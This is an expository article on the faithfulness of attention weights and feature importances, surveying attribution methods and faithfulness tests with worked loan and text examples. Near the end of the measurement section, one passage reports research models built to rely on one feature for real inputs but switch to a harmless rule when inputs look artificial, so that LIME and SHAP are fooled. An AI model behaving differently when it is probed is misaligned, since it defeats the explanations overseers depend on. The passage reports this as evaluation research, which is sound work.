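# Whether Attention Weights and Feature Importances Faithfully Explain Model Predictions

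## What attention weights, feature importances and faithfulness are

Attention weights and feature importances are numbers from inside machine-learning models that people often present as explanations of what a model relied on. An attention weight lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much one position in a sequence, such as a word in a film review, counts in a weighted average the model computes. A feature importance is a score for one input variable, such as a loan applicant's income. Gain importance, a common version for models made of decision trees, measures how much each variable reduced error during training.

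Neither number takes much extra work to obtain, because the model produces attention weights whenever it runs and the training software can tally gain as it builds the trees. People usually see the weights as a heat map over the text (an attention map) and the importances as a bar chart, and they can easily assume that the bright words or the long bars are the reason for the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) noted that, as far as they knew, no one had formally tested this assumption for attention, and researchers have argued about it since.

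### Features, scores and logits

A prediction model is a function that turns a list of inputs, called features, into a number, called a score. In a loan application, the features might be income, existing debt and missed payments; in a text, they are the words, each represented as a vector, or list of numbers. When the model distinguishes between two outcomes, the score is usually a logit, or log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the outcomes. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, a logit of −2 about 12%, and a logit of 1 about 73%. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses a lending model that estimates the probability that an applicant will default. The lender denies the loan if that probability exceeds a threshold.

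With more than two outcomes, the model computes a score for each, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Explanations often concern the score rather than the probability. One reason, given for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), is that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes have fallen.

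### Attention weights

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used attention to fix a weakness in machine translation. Earlier neural translators squeezed the source sentence, however long, into a single vector of fixed length, and they did badly on long sentences. The new model kept one vector for each source word, h₁ to hₙ, and computed a fresh weighted average of them for every word of the translation:

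c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ, where αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

The αs are the attention weights. A small network inside the model computes a relevance score eⱼ for each position j, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If three positions have relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the small network together with the rest of the model to improve the translations. It uses no labels for which words should matter, and it doesn't reward weights for being good explanations.

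Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid of English words against French ones and took the grid to show which source positions the model had treated as more important. For the phrase "European Economic Area", the pattern followed the reversed word order of the French, with "zone" matched to "Area". Other researchers used the same kind of display for classification, where the model makes a single prediction and there is no second sentence to align. In an example from Jain and Wallace, a classifier gives a film review a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the attention map puts heavy weight on the word "waste". A reader could easily conclude from the map that "waste" caused the low score.

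### Tree ensembles

For data in tables, such as loan applications, developers often use ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score. For example, a small invented tree for loan default first tests whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. If so, the score is 1. If not, the tree tests whether debt is above 40% of income. The score is 0 if it is and −2 if it isn't.

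A single tree is seldom accurate enough, so an ensemble adds up the scores of many. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper that describes a popular software package for building such models, write the prediction as

ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

where fₖ(x) is the score of the leaf that input x reaches in tree k. For a yes-or-no outcome the sum can serve as a logit. The package caught on quickly: of 29 winning entries that the competition site Kaggle described on its blog in 2015, 17 used it. Random forests have the same form as these boosted trees and differ in how developers train them, as XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains. Anyone can follow the three-leaf tree above by eye. With hundreds of deeper trees that is hopeless, which is why people turn to a summary such as gain.

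### Local and global explanation

A local explanation explains one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. People normally read attention weights for one input at a time, while gain importance gives a single ranking for the entire model. The two kinds of explanation are easy to tell apart in a linear model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives a feature's coefficient as its global importance, and the coefficient times the feature's value as its contribution to one prediction.

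The difference matters in practice. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, trained a random forest to predict heart disease from 1,189 patient records. A global measure closely related to gain gave high importance to chest pain type and ST slope, an electrocardiogram reading. The researchers then broke down the prediction for one patient picked at random. Chest pain type had lowered that patient's predicted risk by 0.15, and ST slope had raised it by 0.14. The global ranking could not show either effect, because it gives no direction and is the same for every patient.

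### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness is a system in which one component makes the decision and another, a text generator, writes a justification for it. Developers train the generator on explanations that people wrote, so it learns to produce justifications that a person would find reasonable. Nothing in that training ties the justification to the computation behind the decision, so a reader cannot tell from the justification whether the two match.

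Much of attention's early appeal was its plausibility in this sense. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that their word alignments agreed well with intuition, a fair check in translation, where a bilingual reader knows which words correspond. The map highlighting "waste" also agrees with intuition because a human reader would have picked that word, but the classifier may have arrived at the same prediction in another way.

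Definitions differ on what a faithful explanation has to match. Jacovi and Goldberg say it should match the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues refer to the model's behaviour for a particular input. Behaviour is easier to check, because anyone who can run the model can delete part of the input and see how the score changes. Many tests of faithfulness do this. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against a yes-or-no standard, because an explanation simplifies the model and is therefore bound to be wrong on some inputs. A critic can nearly always find one. They asked for a graded measure that would show when a method is faithful enough for a given use.

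Explanations of lending decisions have to meet a high standard. A US lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. If the explanation behind that notice is plausible but unfaithful, the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong problem. Shanklin and colleagues point to a worse risk, that the lender could name an innocuous reason when the denial was actually based on a legally protected characteristic, such as race. A gain ranking cannot supply the reasons by itself, because it would give every rejected applicant the same list. An attention map is specific to the individual case, but that alone does not make it faithful.

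### Gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values

Researchers can't check an explanation against a list of the true reasons for a model's predictions, because no one has such a list. They instead compare attention weights and feature importances with other measures of influence whose meaning is clear.

The gradient of the score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays the same. Simonyan and colleagues computed it for every pixel of an image and ranked the pixels by its size, reasoning that a small change to a pixel with a large gradient changes the class score a lot. The calculation is fast, taking one backward pass through the network. But the gradient describes the score only close to the actual input, and may be a poor guide to what would happen if a whole word were removed. It is useless for tree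 ensembles, because their output changes in steps. If an applicant's debt rises from 45% of income to 46%, the small tree above returns the same score, so the gradient is zero.

Leave-one-out removal tests the bigger change directly by deleting one feature, running the model again and recording the difference in the output. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) does this with words in film reviews, measuring the change in the log-probability of the correct label. The result can be negative, meaning the model does better without the word. For example, the model was more likely to correctly label one review as negative after "revelatory" was removed from the phrase "flat, but with a revelatory performance".

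Most models of tabular data cannot skip a feature, so the analyst has to replace its value, usually with one from a reference input or set of inputs. For example, say an applicant has missed a payment and has debt at 45% of income, and the reference is someone with a clean record and low debt. The small tree scores the applicant at 1. Replacing the applicant's payment record with the reference's lowers the score to 0, so the missed payment has a leave-one-out importance of 1. Replacing only the debt leaves the score at 1, so debt has an importance of 0. Yet high debt alone would raise the reference applicant's score from −2 to 0. Leave-one-out misses a feature's influence when another feature is enough to keep the score unchanged.

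Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with such overlaps by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order. Chen and colleagues explain the idea with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's Shapley value is the average rise in profit when that employee joins those already there. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) united several ways of explaining predictions under this idea and named the result SHAP. The features replace the employees, and the model's output replaces the profit. In the simplest version, a feature has the reference's value until it joins, when it takes the applicant's value.

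With two features there are only two orders. Both start from the reference score of −2 and end at the applicant's score of 1.

| Order of joining | Change when debt joins | Change when the missed payment joins |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | from −2 to 0: +2 | from 0 to 1: +1 |
| Missed payment first | from 1 to 1: 0 | from −2 to 1: +3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 2 |

The two values add up to 3, the distance between the reference and the applicant, while the leave-one-out figures add up to only 1. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values combine this property with two others: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. Shapley values can take a lot of computation, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each new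 feature and passes a million at twenty features.

For the same applicant and the same three-leaf tree, debt gets 0 by leave-one-out and 1 by Shapley value. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of changing only this applicant's debt, while the Shapley value is debt's share of the gap between the predictions for this applicant and the reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score each feature's contribution to a prediction, conclude that none of them is free of assumptions. The choice of reference is one such assumption, and it can determine the score. If the reference is someone who also has high debt but has never missed a payment, the Shapley value of this applicant's debt drops to 0.

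## How faithfulness is measured

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something and checking whether the result fits the explanation. Usually they change the input, for instance by deleting the words with the highest attributions (scores meant to measure how much each feature contributed) and running the model again. In other tests, they retrain the model, scramble its weights, or use artificial data in which they chose the features that determine the correct output. Tests of the same explanation often give conflicting results, partly because they check different claims and partly because the procedures have flaws.

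### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two measures that later work uses widely. Both apply to a set of words R that an explanation singles out. If s(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

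A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the words the model relied on should lower its score. It should also have low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should barely lower the score. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the explanation is the single word "waste". If the probability falls to 0.60 without that word, comprehensiveness is 0.30. If it falls to 0.85 with only that word, sufficiency is 0.05.

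Attention weights give every word a number and don't pick out a set, so the tester has to decide how many of the top words to count. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the results. They adapted this from a measure for image heat maps, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), in which the tester removes features in rank order for L steps and averages the falls in the score:

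AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [s(x) − s(x without the top k features)], for k = 0 to L

They then compared several ways of scoring words on the same classifiers. One was LIME, which reruns the classifier on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the results. The table gives each method's averages for film reviews and for inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

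| Source of word scores | Reviews: comprehensiveness (high is good) | Reviews: sufficiency (low is good) | Inference: comprehensiveness | Inference: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The random row is needed because deleting half the words of a text will hurt almost any classifier. Attention was clearly better than random on reviews, but on inference it was barely better by comprehensiveness and worse by sufficiency. Of the four sources, attention agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence in the reviews, which made its scores the most plausible on that dataset, though they were not the most faithful.

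### When the two measures disagree

Suppose a lending model uses two facts about an applicant, A and B, and outputs 1 (deny) if either is adverse. Both are adverse for this applicant, but the explanation names only A. The tester removes a fact by replacing it with a favourable value.

With only A left, the output is still 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible value. With A removed, B still triggers the denial and the output is again 1, so comprehensiveness is 0 too, which is the worst possible value. Now change the rule so that the model denies only if A and B are both adverse. The verdicts reverse:

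| Rule | Output with A alone | Output without A | Sufficiency of "A" | Comprehensiveness of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny if A or B is adverse | 1 | 1 | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| Deny only if both are adverse | 0 | 0 | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

Both measures are correct. Under the first rule, A was enough for a denial but not necessary, and under the second it was necessary but not enough. The longer explanation "A and B" scores perfectly on both measures under both rules, but it leaves out what the applicant most needs to know, which is whether they must fix both problems, as under the first rule, or only one, as under the second.

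### Insertion and deletion curves

For images, researchers more often draw a curve over the whole ranking. An insertion curve starts from an input with everything masked and restores the features one by one, most important first. The better the ranking, the sooner the score recovers. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write the area under the curve for d features as

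AUC = (1/d) × Σ s(x with only the top i features kept), for i = 1 to d

For a deletion curve, the tester starts with the full image and removes the most important features first. If the ranking is good, the model's score drops early and the area under the curve is small. Many papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number. By convention, missing pixels are black in the deletion test and blurred in the insertion test.

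One ranking of features can't always be best at every point on the curve. For example, a score might reach 0.5 if feature C is present and 1 if features A and B are both present, while A or B alone adds nothing. The best single feature is then C, but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking can get both right. Møller and colleagues call the assumption that this never happens monotonicity. They concede that this assumption, which anyone who shows a single heat map also makes, is arguably unrealistic for many real models.

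### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

The measures so far use only the order of the features. Attributions are also amounts, and infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests whether the amounts are right. The tester draws random changes I to the input, uses the attributions φ to predict how far each change will lower the score, and averages the squared errors:

infidelity = average of (Σ φⱼIⱼ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

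Lower values mean the explanation is more faithful. The three-leaf loan tree from the previous section shows how much the score depends on which changes the tester makes to the input. For the applicant's debt and missed payment, leave-one-out gave 0 and 1, while the Shapley values were 1 and 2. Each Iⱼ is 1 if the tester replaces feature j with the reference's value and 0 if not.

| Replaced feature | Actual fall in score | Fall predicted by leave-one-out | Fall predicted by Shapley values |
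|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missed payment | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 3 |

For the same model, applicant and attributions, infidelity depends on which features the tester replaces. If the tester replaces one feature at a time, infidelity is 0 for leave-one-out and 1 for the Shapley values. If the tester always replaces both, it is 4 for leave-one-out and 0 for the Shapley values. If the tester is equally likely to replace the first feature, the second, or both, the Shapley values have the lower infidelity, 0.67 compared with 1.33.

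Faithfulness correlation is more lenient. The tester picks random sets of features, all of the same size, replaces each set with reference values, and computes the correlation between the drops in the score and the sums of the sets' attributions. With sets of one feature, both methods in the table get a correlation of 1, because both give the missed payment the higher attribution. The Shapley values overstate both single-feature effects by 1, but this doesn't change the correlation, and neither would doubling every attribution.

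### PGI and PGU

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a software framework for comparing explanations of tabular models, included two measures that change features slightly and don't remove them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average change in the predicted probability when the tester adds a little random noise to the top k features and holds the rest fixed. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) reverses the roles:

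PGI = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, with noise on the top k features

PGU = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, with noise on all the others

The framework combines the results over all values of k. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. Both measures use the absolute size of the change, so they can't detect when an explanation gets the direction of an effect wrong, which would be a serious error in a list of reasons for a denial.

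Small noise also works better for testing some models than others. Agarwal and colleagues tested neural networks and logistic regression, whose outputs change smoothly. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps, so a little noise on an important feature may not cross any threshold, and PGI can then be zero for both good and bad explanations.

### Eight criteria in one form

Shanklin and colleagues showed how stark the disagreements can be. They constructed a model with four features and three sets of attributions for the same prediction. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each picked a different winner:

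| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency of the top two (low is good) | Comprehensiveness of the top two (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

To find out where such conflicts come from, they rewrote eight published criteria as versions of one formula:

faithfulness = A[ℓ(x, x′)], with x′ drawn from ν

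Here ν determines which altered inputs x′ the tester compares with the original, ℓ is the rule for grading the model's response to each, and A is the way of combining the grades, usually an average. For comprehensiveness there is a single altered input, the text without R, and the grade is the fall in the score. AOPC has the same grading rule but more altered inputs. For infidelity the grade is the squared error with a minus sign, so that higher is better. Each rewritten criterion ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The eight fall into three groups according to the claim they test:

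| Claim about the model | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The attributions predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| The score depends on the top features | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| The top features are enough, or the others make little difference | Sufficiency, insertion curve, PGU |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria measure different things. An explanation that consists of the word "A" can mean that the denial depended on A or that A was enough for a denial. In the either-or case, the first claim is false and the second is true. The tester therefore has to decide what the explanation is supposed to claim and justify that choice by how the explanation will be used, as the paper tries to do for credit denials.

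This is persuasive for the eight criteria, since no improvement in measurement would make comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree about the either-or model. But the formula covers only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so it leaves out tests that alter the model. It also leaves out what Shanklin and colleagues treat as a rival idea of faithfulness, that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation. This gap matters for attention weights, which are part of that computation.

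### Inputs the model never saw

Even when everyone agrees on the claim being tested, removing or replacing features can give a misleading result because the altered inputs may be unlike the training data. A review may be missing its key words, or a photograph may have thousands of grey pixels. In a loan table, replacing one value can produce a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history. Training gives no assurance of how a model will behave on such inputs. If the score falls, the removed features may have been important, or the model may be reacting to the unusual input.

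Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier identified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, so most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy came from how different they were from the photographs it was trained on.

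### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues developed a test based on retraining, called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the method being tested, replaces the highest-ranked pixels (for example, the top 10%) with the average colour, trains a new model on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The tester then repeats this for larger percentages. The better the attributions, the further accuracy should fall. Three basic methods, including plain gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

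This method takes a lot of computing time. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets and trained five networks for each combination, for a total of 1,350 training runs.

A less obvious drawback is that ROAR no longer tests the original model. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, points out that a series of retrained models indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular model used. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original model relied on only one.

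An experiment that Hooker and colleagues offered in support of ROAR illustrates the problem. They generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four contained a signal about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the four informative features, which they counted as a success for ROAR. But in their formula a strong shared noise runs through all 16 features, and a linear model does best by using the 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four, so the original model did rely on the 12. A retrained model can do without them because it can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. The version without retraining was therefore arguably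 a more accurate test of what the original model used.

Retraining also lets the new model learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If an attribution method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the model can learn to recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

ROAR scores can improve when an attribution map gets worse. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on a variant called ROAD in 78 of 81. Scores seem to improve because the test removes pixels in solid patches when the map is blurred. On bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% when half the pixels were removed one by one at random,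 but 28% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed.

They also proved that the failure can be complete. Suppose the data has two random binary features and a label that always equals the first. An attribution map points to whichever feature the model relies on, which is the second in half the cases. A map that always points to the first feature instead would contain no information about the model, but it would get the best possible ROAR score, because removing the first feature always removes the information that determines the label.

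### Controlling how much text remains

For language models, where retraining is seldom affordable, researchers have tried gentler changes to the input. In a pair of measures called Soft-NS and Soft-NC, the tester blanks out each word's vector at random, with a probability that depends on its attribution. For Soft-NS, a version of sufficiency, a word with an attribution of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. For Soft-NC, a version of comprehensiveness, it has an 80% chance of going. The tester then computes the Hellinger distance H, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the change:

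Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H) / H₀

Soft-NC = H / H₀

where H₀ is the distance when every word is blank. High values are good for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these measures reward methods for giving high scores in general. In their tests on film reviews with Llama, an open-weight language model that predicts text one word at a time, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while attention weights kept 17. Because they kept more of the text, the random attributions got a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than attention (0.052) and the five other established methods tested.

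Their remedy is to raise every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π. Attributions of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, for example, average 0.37. If the target is 0.53, α is ½ and the attributions become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The order stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected share of the text. The tester repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

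With this correction, attention beat random attributions on sufficiency for both language models, by 0.493 to 0.427 and by 0.461 to 0.365. On comprehensiveness, attention was slightly behind on one model (0.768 to 0.779) and slightly ahead on the other (0.507 to 0.499). In general, the methods beat random only when the target was above about half. Huang and Chan could not determine whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. They also acknowledge that a text with blanked-out vectors is still unlike natural text, so the off-distribution problem remains.

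### Randomised weights and known drivers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test that takes less computation and doesn't require removing any inputs. A saliency map is a heat map of attributions over an image. The tester replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. The tester can randomize all the layers at once, add one layer after another, or randomize a single layer while the others stay trained. If the map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the model learned. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights change the explanation, as they should. In a second test, the tester trains another model on shuffled labels and compares the two models' maps. This test also works for tree ensembles, which have no layers of weights to randomize.

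*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method, among the methods found to be insensitive to the model's weights. But the outcome of the check depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that contain two objects, with one model trained to recognise the first and another trained to recognise the second. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. Even a pass is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that ranked the features in exactly the wrong order would also react to new weights.

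Another advantage of the two-object images is that experimenters know what the right answer should look like. Artificial data can provide this for tables too, but a model may not use the features that determine the labels. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dataset in which the labels depend only on features A and B, while C and D are correlated with them. A model may learn to use C and D and still be accurate. An explanation that correctly identifies C and D would then score badly, because it is scored against how the labels were generated rather than what the model uses. To avoid this, they generate independent features in well-separated clusters, with a random set of features determining the labels in each cluster. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data must use the features that determine the labels. Such data is less realistic, since features such as income, debt and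 missed payments are seldom independent.

Logistic regression needs no artificial data, because its coefficients can be read directly. Agarwal and colleagues used them as the right answer on a dataset of home-equity credit lines. Gradients matched the top features perfectly (1.000), while SHAP (0.195) was hardly better than random (0.149). This test favours gradients because the gradient of a logistic regression's logit is its list of coefficients. A SHAP value also depends on how far the applicant is from the reference, so a feature with a large coefficient can have a small SHAP value if the applicant's value is close to the reference. Gradients also scored higher than SHAP on PGI, at 0.076 to 0.045, for a related reason. When every feature receives the same small noise, those with the largest coefficients change the score most.

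### Training on the test

Møller and colleagues trained an explanation method directly on the insertion and deletion curves. In their method, Ra-NEM, a second network ranks the pixels using the internal representations of a fixed image classifier. At each training step they choose a random number k, keep the top k pixels, replace the others with black, blur or random noise, and adjust the second network to raise the probability of the original class. Choosing the top k is all-or-nothing and gives no useful gradient, so they add random noise to the ranking scores and use a smooth approximation.

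On 1,000 photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM had the highest average difference between the insertion and deletion areas, 0.494. RISE, an established method that masks random parts of the image, scored 0.422, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image, scored 0.374. But Ra-NEM came only fifth on one classifier. Møller and colleagues say this is because it predicts a ranking for each new image without optimising the ranking on that image.

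After such training, a high score shows that the optimisation worked and that the top pixels keep the class probability up when black, blur or noise covers the rest. It is not evidence that the curves measure faithfulness, which the paper explicitly assumes. It also doesn't rule out that the second network has learned to exploit the classifier's quirks on masked images, where the classifier's behaviour is least reliable. Møller and colleagues reply that they vary both the type of masking and the number of pixels, and that Ra-NEM also does well on other tests. Its maps changed almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights (a rank correlation of 0.051), and small changes to the image affected its maps less than those of any other method. On one classifier, removing 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the predicted class, against 24.2% for RISE. That last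 result is not fully independent of the training, which also often turned removed pixels black. Their comparison includes no images where it is known what drives the prediction, such as the two-object pictures, which would be a harder test to pass by accident.

An explanation method can share a test's weakness even if nobody trained it on that test. LIME and SHAP compute attributions from the model's responses to altered inputs, and the faithfulness measures PGI and PGU also rely on altered inputs. Researchers have built deceptive models that rely on one feature for real inputs but switch to a harmless rule when an input looks artificial, so LIME and SHAP report the harmless rule. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) reports that, on such models, PGI failed to tell genuine explanations from spurious ones in 3 of 10 comparisons and PGU failed in 7 of 10.

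## How attention weights feed into a prediction, and why a high weight can have little effect

In a removal test, the tester changes an input and observes the score. With attention, the tester can also examine how the weights enter the prediction, because the calculation is short. Each weight multiplies a vector, but an attention map shows only the weight.

### From scores to output

Today's language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain several attention units, called heads. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps one vector for each. To update the vector at position i, a head takes four steps:

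1. It multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, which gives a query for position i, and a key and a value for every position j.
2. It computes a relevance score for each j, the dot product of i's query and j's key divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key.
3. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix.

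The last step is linear, so the order of operations doesn't matter. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to write the output as

yᵢ = αᵢ₁f(x₁) + αᵢ₂f(x₂) + … + αᵢₙf(xₙ)

where f(x) is a token's value vector after the output matrix. The queries and keys determine the αs, and f determines what each α multiplies.

Many of the classifiers in the early debate were simpler. An encoder turned the words into vectors h₁ to hₙ, a single attention layer averaged them, and a final linear layer computed the logit from the average. If w holds the weights of that final layer and b is a constant, then

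logit = α₁(w·h₁) + α₂(w·h₂) + … + αₙ(w·hₙ) + b

The number w·hⱼ is what position j adds to the logit per unit of attention weight. Take a text of two tokens, with b = 0:

| Token | Attention weight | Added to the logit per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.1 | 4 | 0.40 |

The logit is 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 62%. An attention map would show the first token nine times as bright as the second, but the second contributes four-fifths of the logit.

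Deleting a token gives a stranger result, because the softmax then spreads the full weight over the remaining tokens. Without the second token, the first has a weight of 1 and the logit falls to 0.1. Without the first token, the second has a weight of 1 and the logit rises to 4, a probability of 98%. Although the first token's own contribution is small and positive, its presence lowers the prediction by taking weight that would otherwise go to the second. If the tester instead sets the first token's weight to zero and leaves the second at 0.1, the logit falls to 0.40, so the direction of the first token's effect depends on how the tester removes it.

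### The size of the value vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed replacing α with the length of the whole term, ‖αf(x)‖, often called norm-weighted attention. They tried it on BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large weights on the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own, and that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. The weights had little effect because the largest ones tended to multiply the shortest vectors. For separators, the weight and the length of f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

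BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, not lower attention weights. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's attention weight was almost unrelated to how common it was (0.06). An attention map shows only the weights, so it doesn't show this effect.

Length is still an incomplete measure of influence because it ignores direction. In the one-layer classifier, a long vector at right angles to w adds nothing to the logit, and one that points in the opposite direction to w lowers it. Norm-weighted attention gives both the same score as a vector of equal length that raises the logit.

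### Attention sinks

The separator is an example of an attention sink, a token that gets a lot of attention but adds little. In current language models, the sink is usually the first token of the text. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. One explanation is that a head's weights have to add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when nothing in the text is useful to that head. Weight on a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that across five open-weight models, the first token's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head.

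Some models that read both images and text have attention sinks among the image patches. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), these patches received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image in most of the affected models, but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector. Subtracting their contribution barely changed the output's direction.

A sink's high attention weight is a poor guide to its influence, but sinks can't always be ignored when reading an attention map. The same paper found an exception in Google's Gemma-4, in layers that only cover a limited window of text and can't reach the sink at the start of the input. The image sinks in those layers had value vectors of ordinary size, and subtracting them changed the output a great deal. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that sink vectors in a Llama model point against those of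 meaningful tokens and partly cancel them. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink carries information about the whole input that shapes the model's output.

### Vectors that already mix several words

An attention map over a text labels each weight with a word, but the weight applies to a vector that may contain information from many words. This is true even of classifiers with one attention layer. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) point out in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* that a bidirectional recurrent encoder, which reads the text in both directions, puts information from the whole sequence into every vector.

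Suppose that in the two-token example, three-quarters of the second position's contribution comes from information that the encoder carried over from the first word. The first word then accounts for 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39 of the logit and the second for 0.10. The attention map also ranks the first word higher, but this agreement is a coincidence because the weights don't reflect the transfer.

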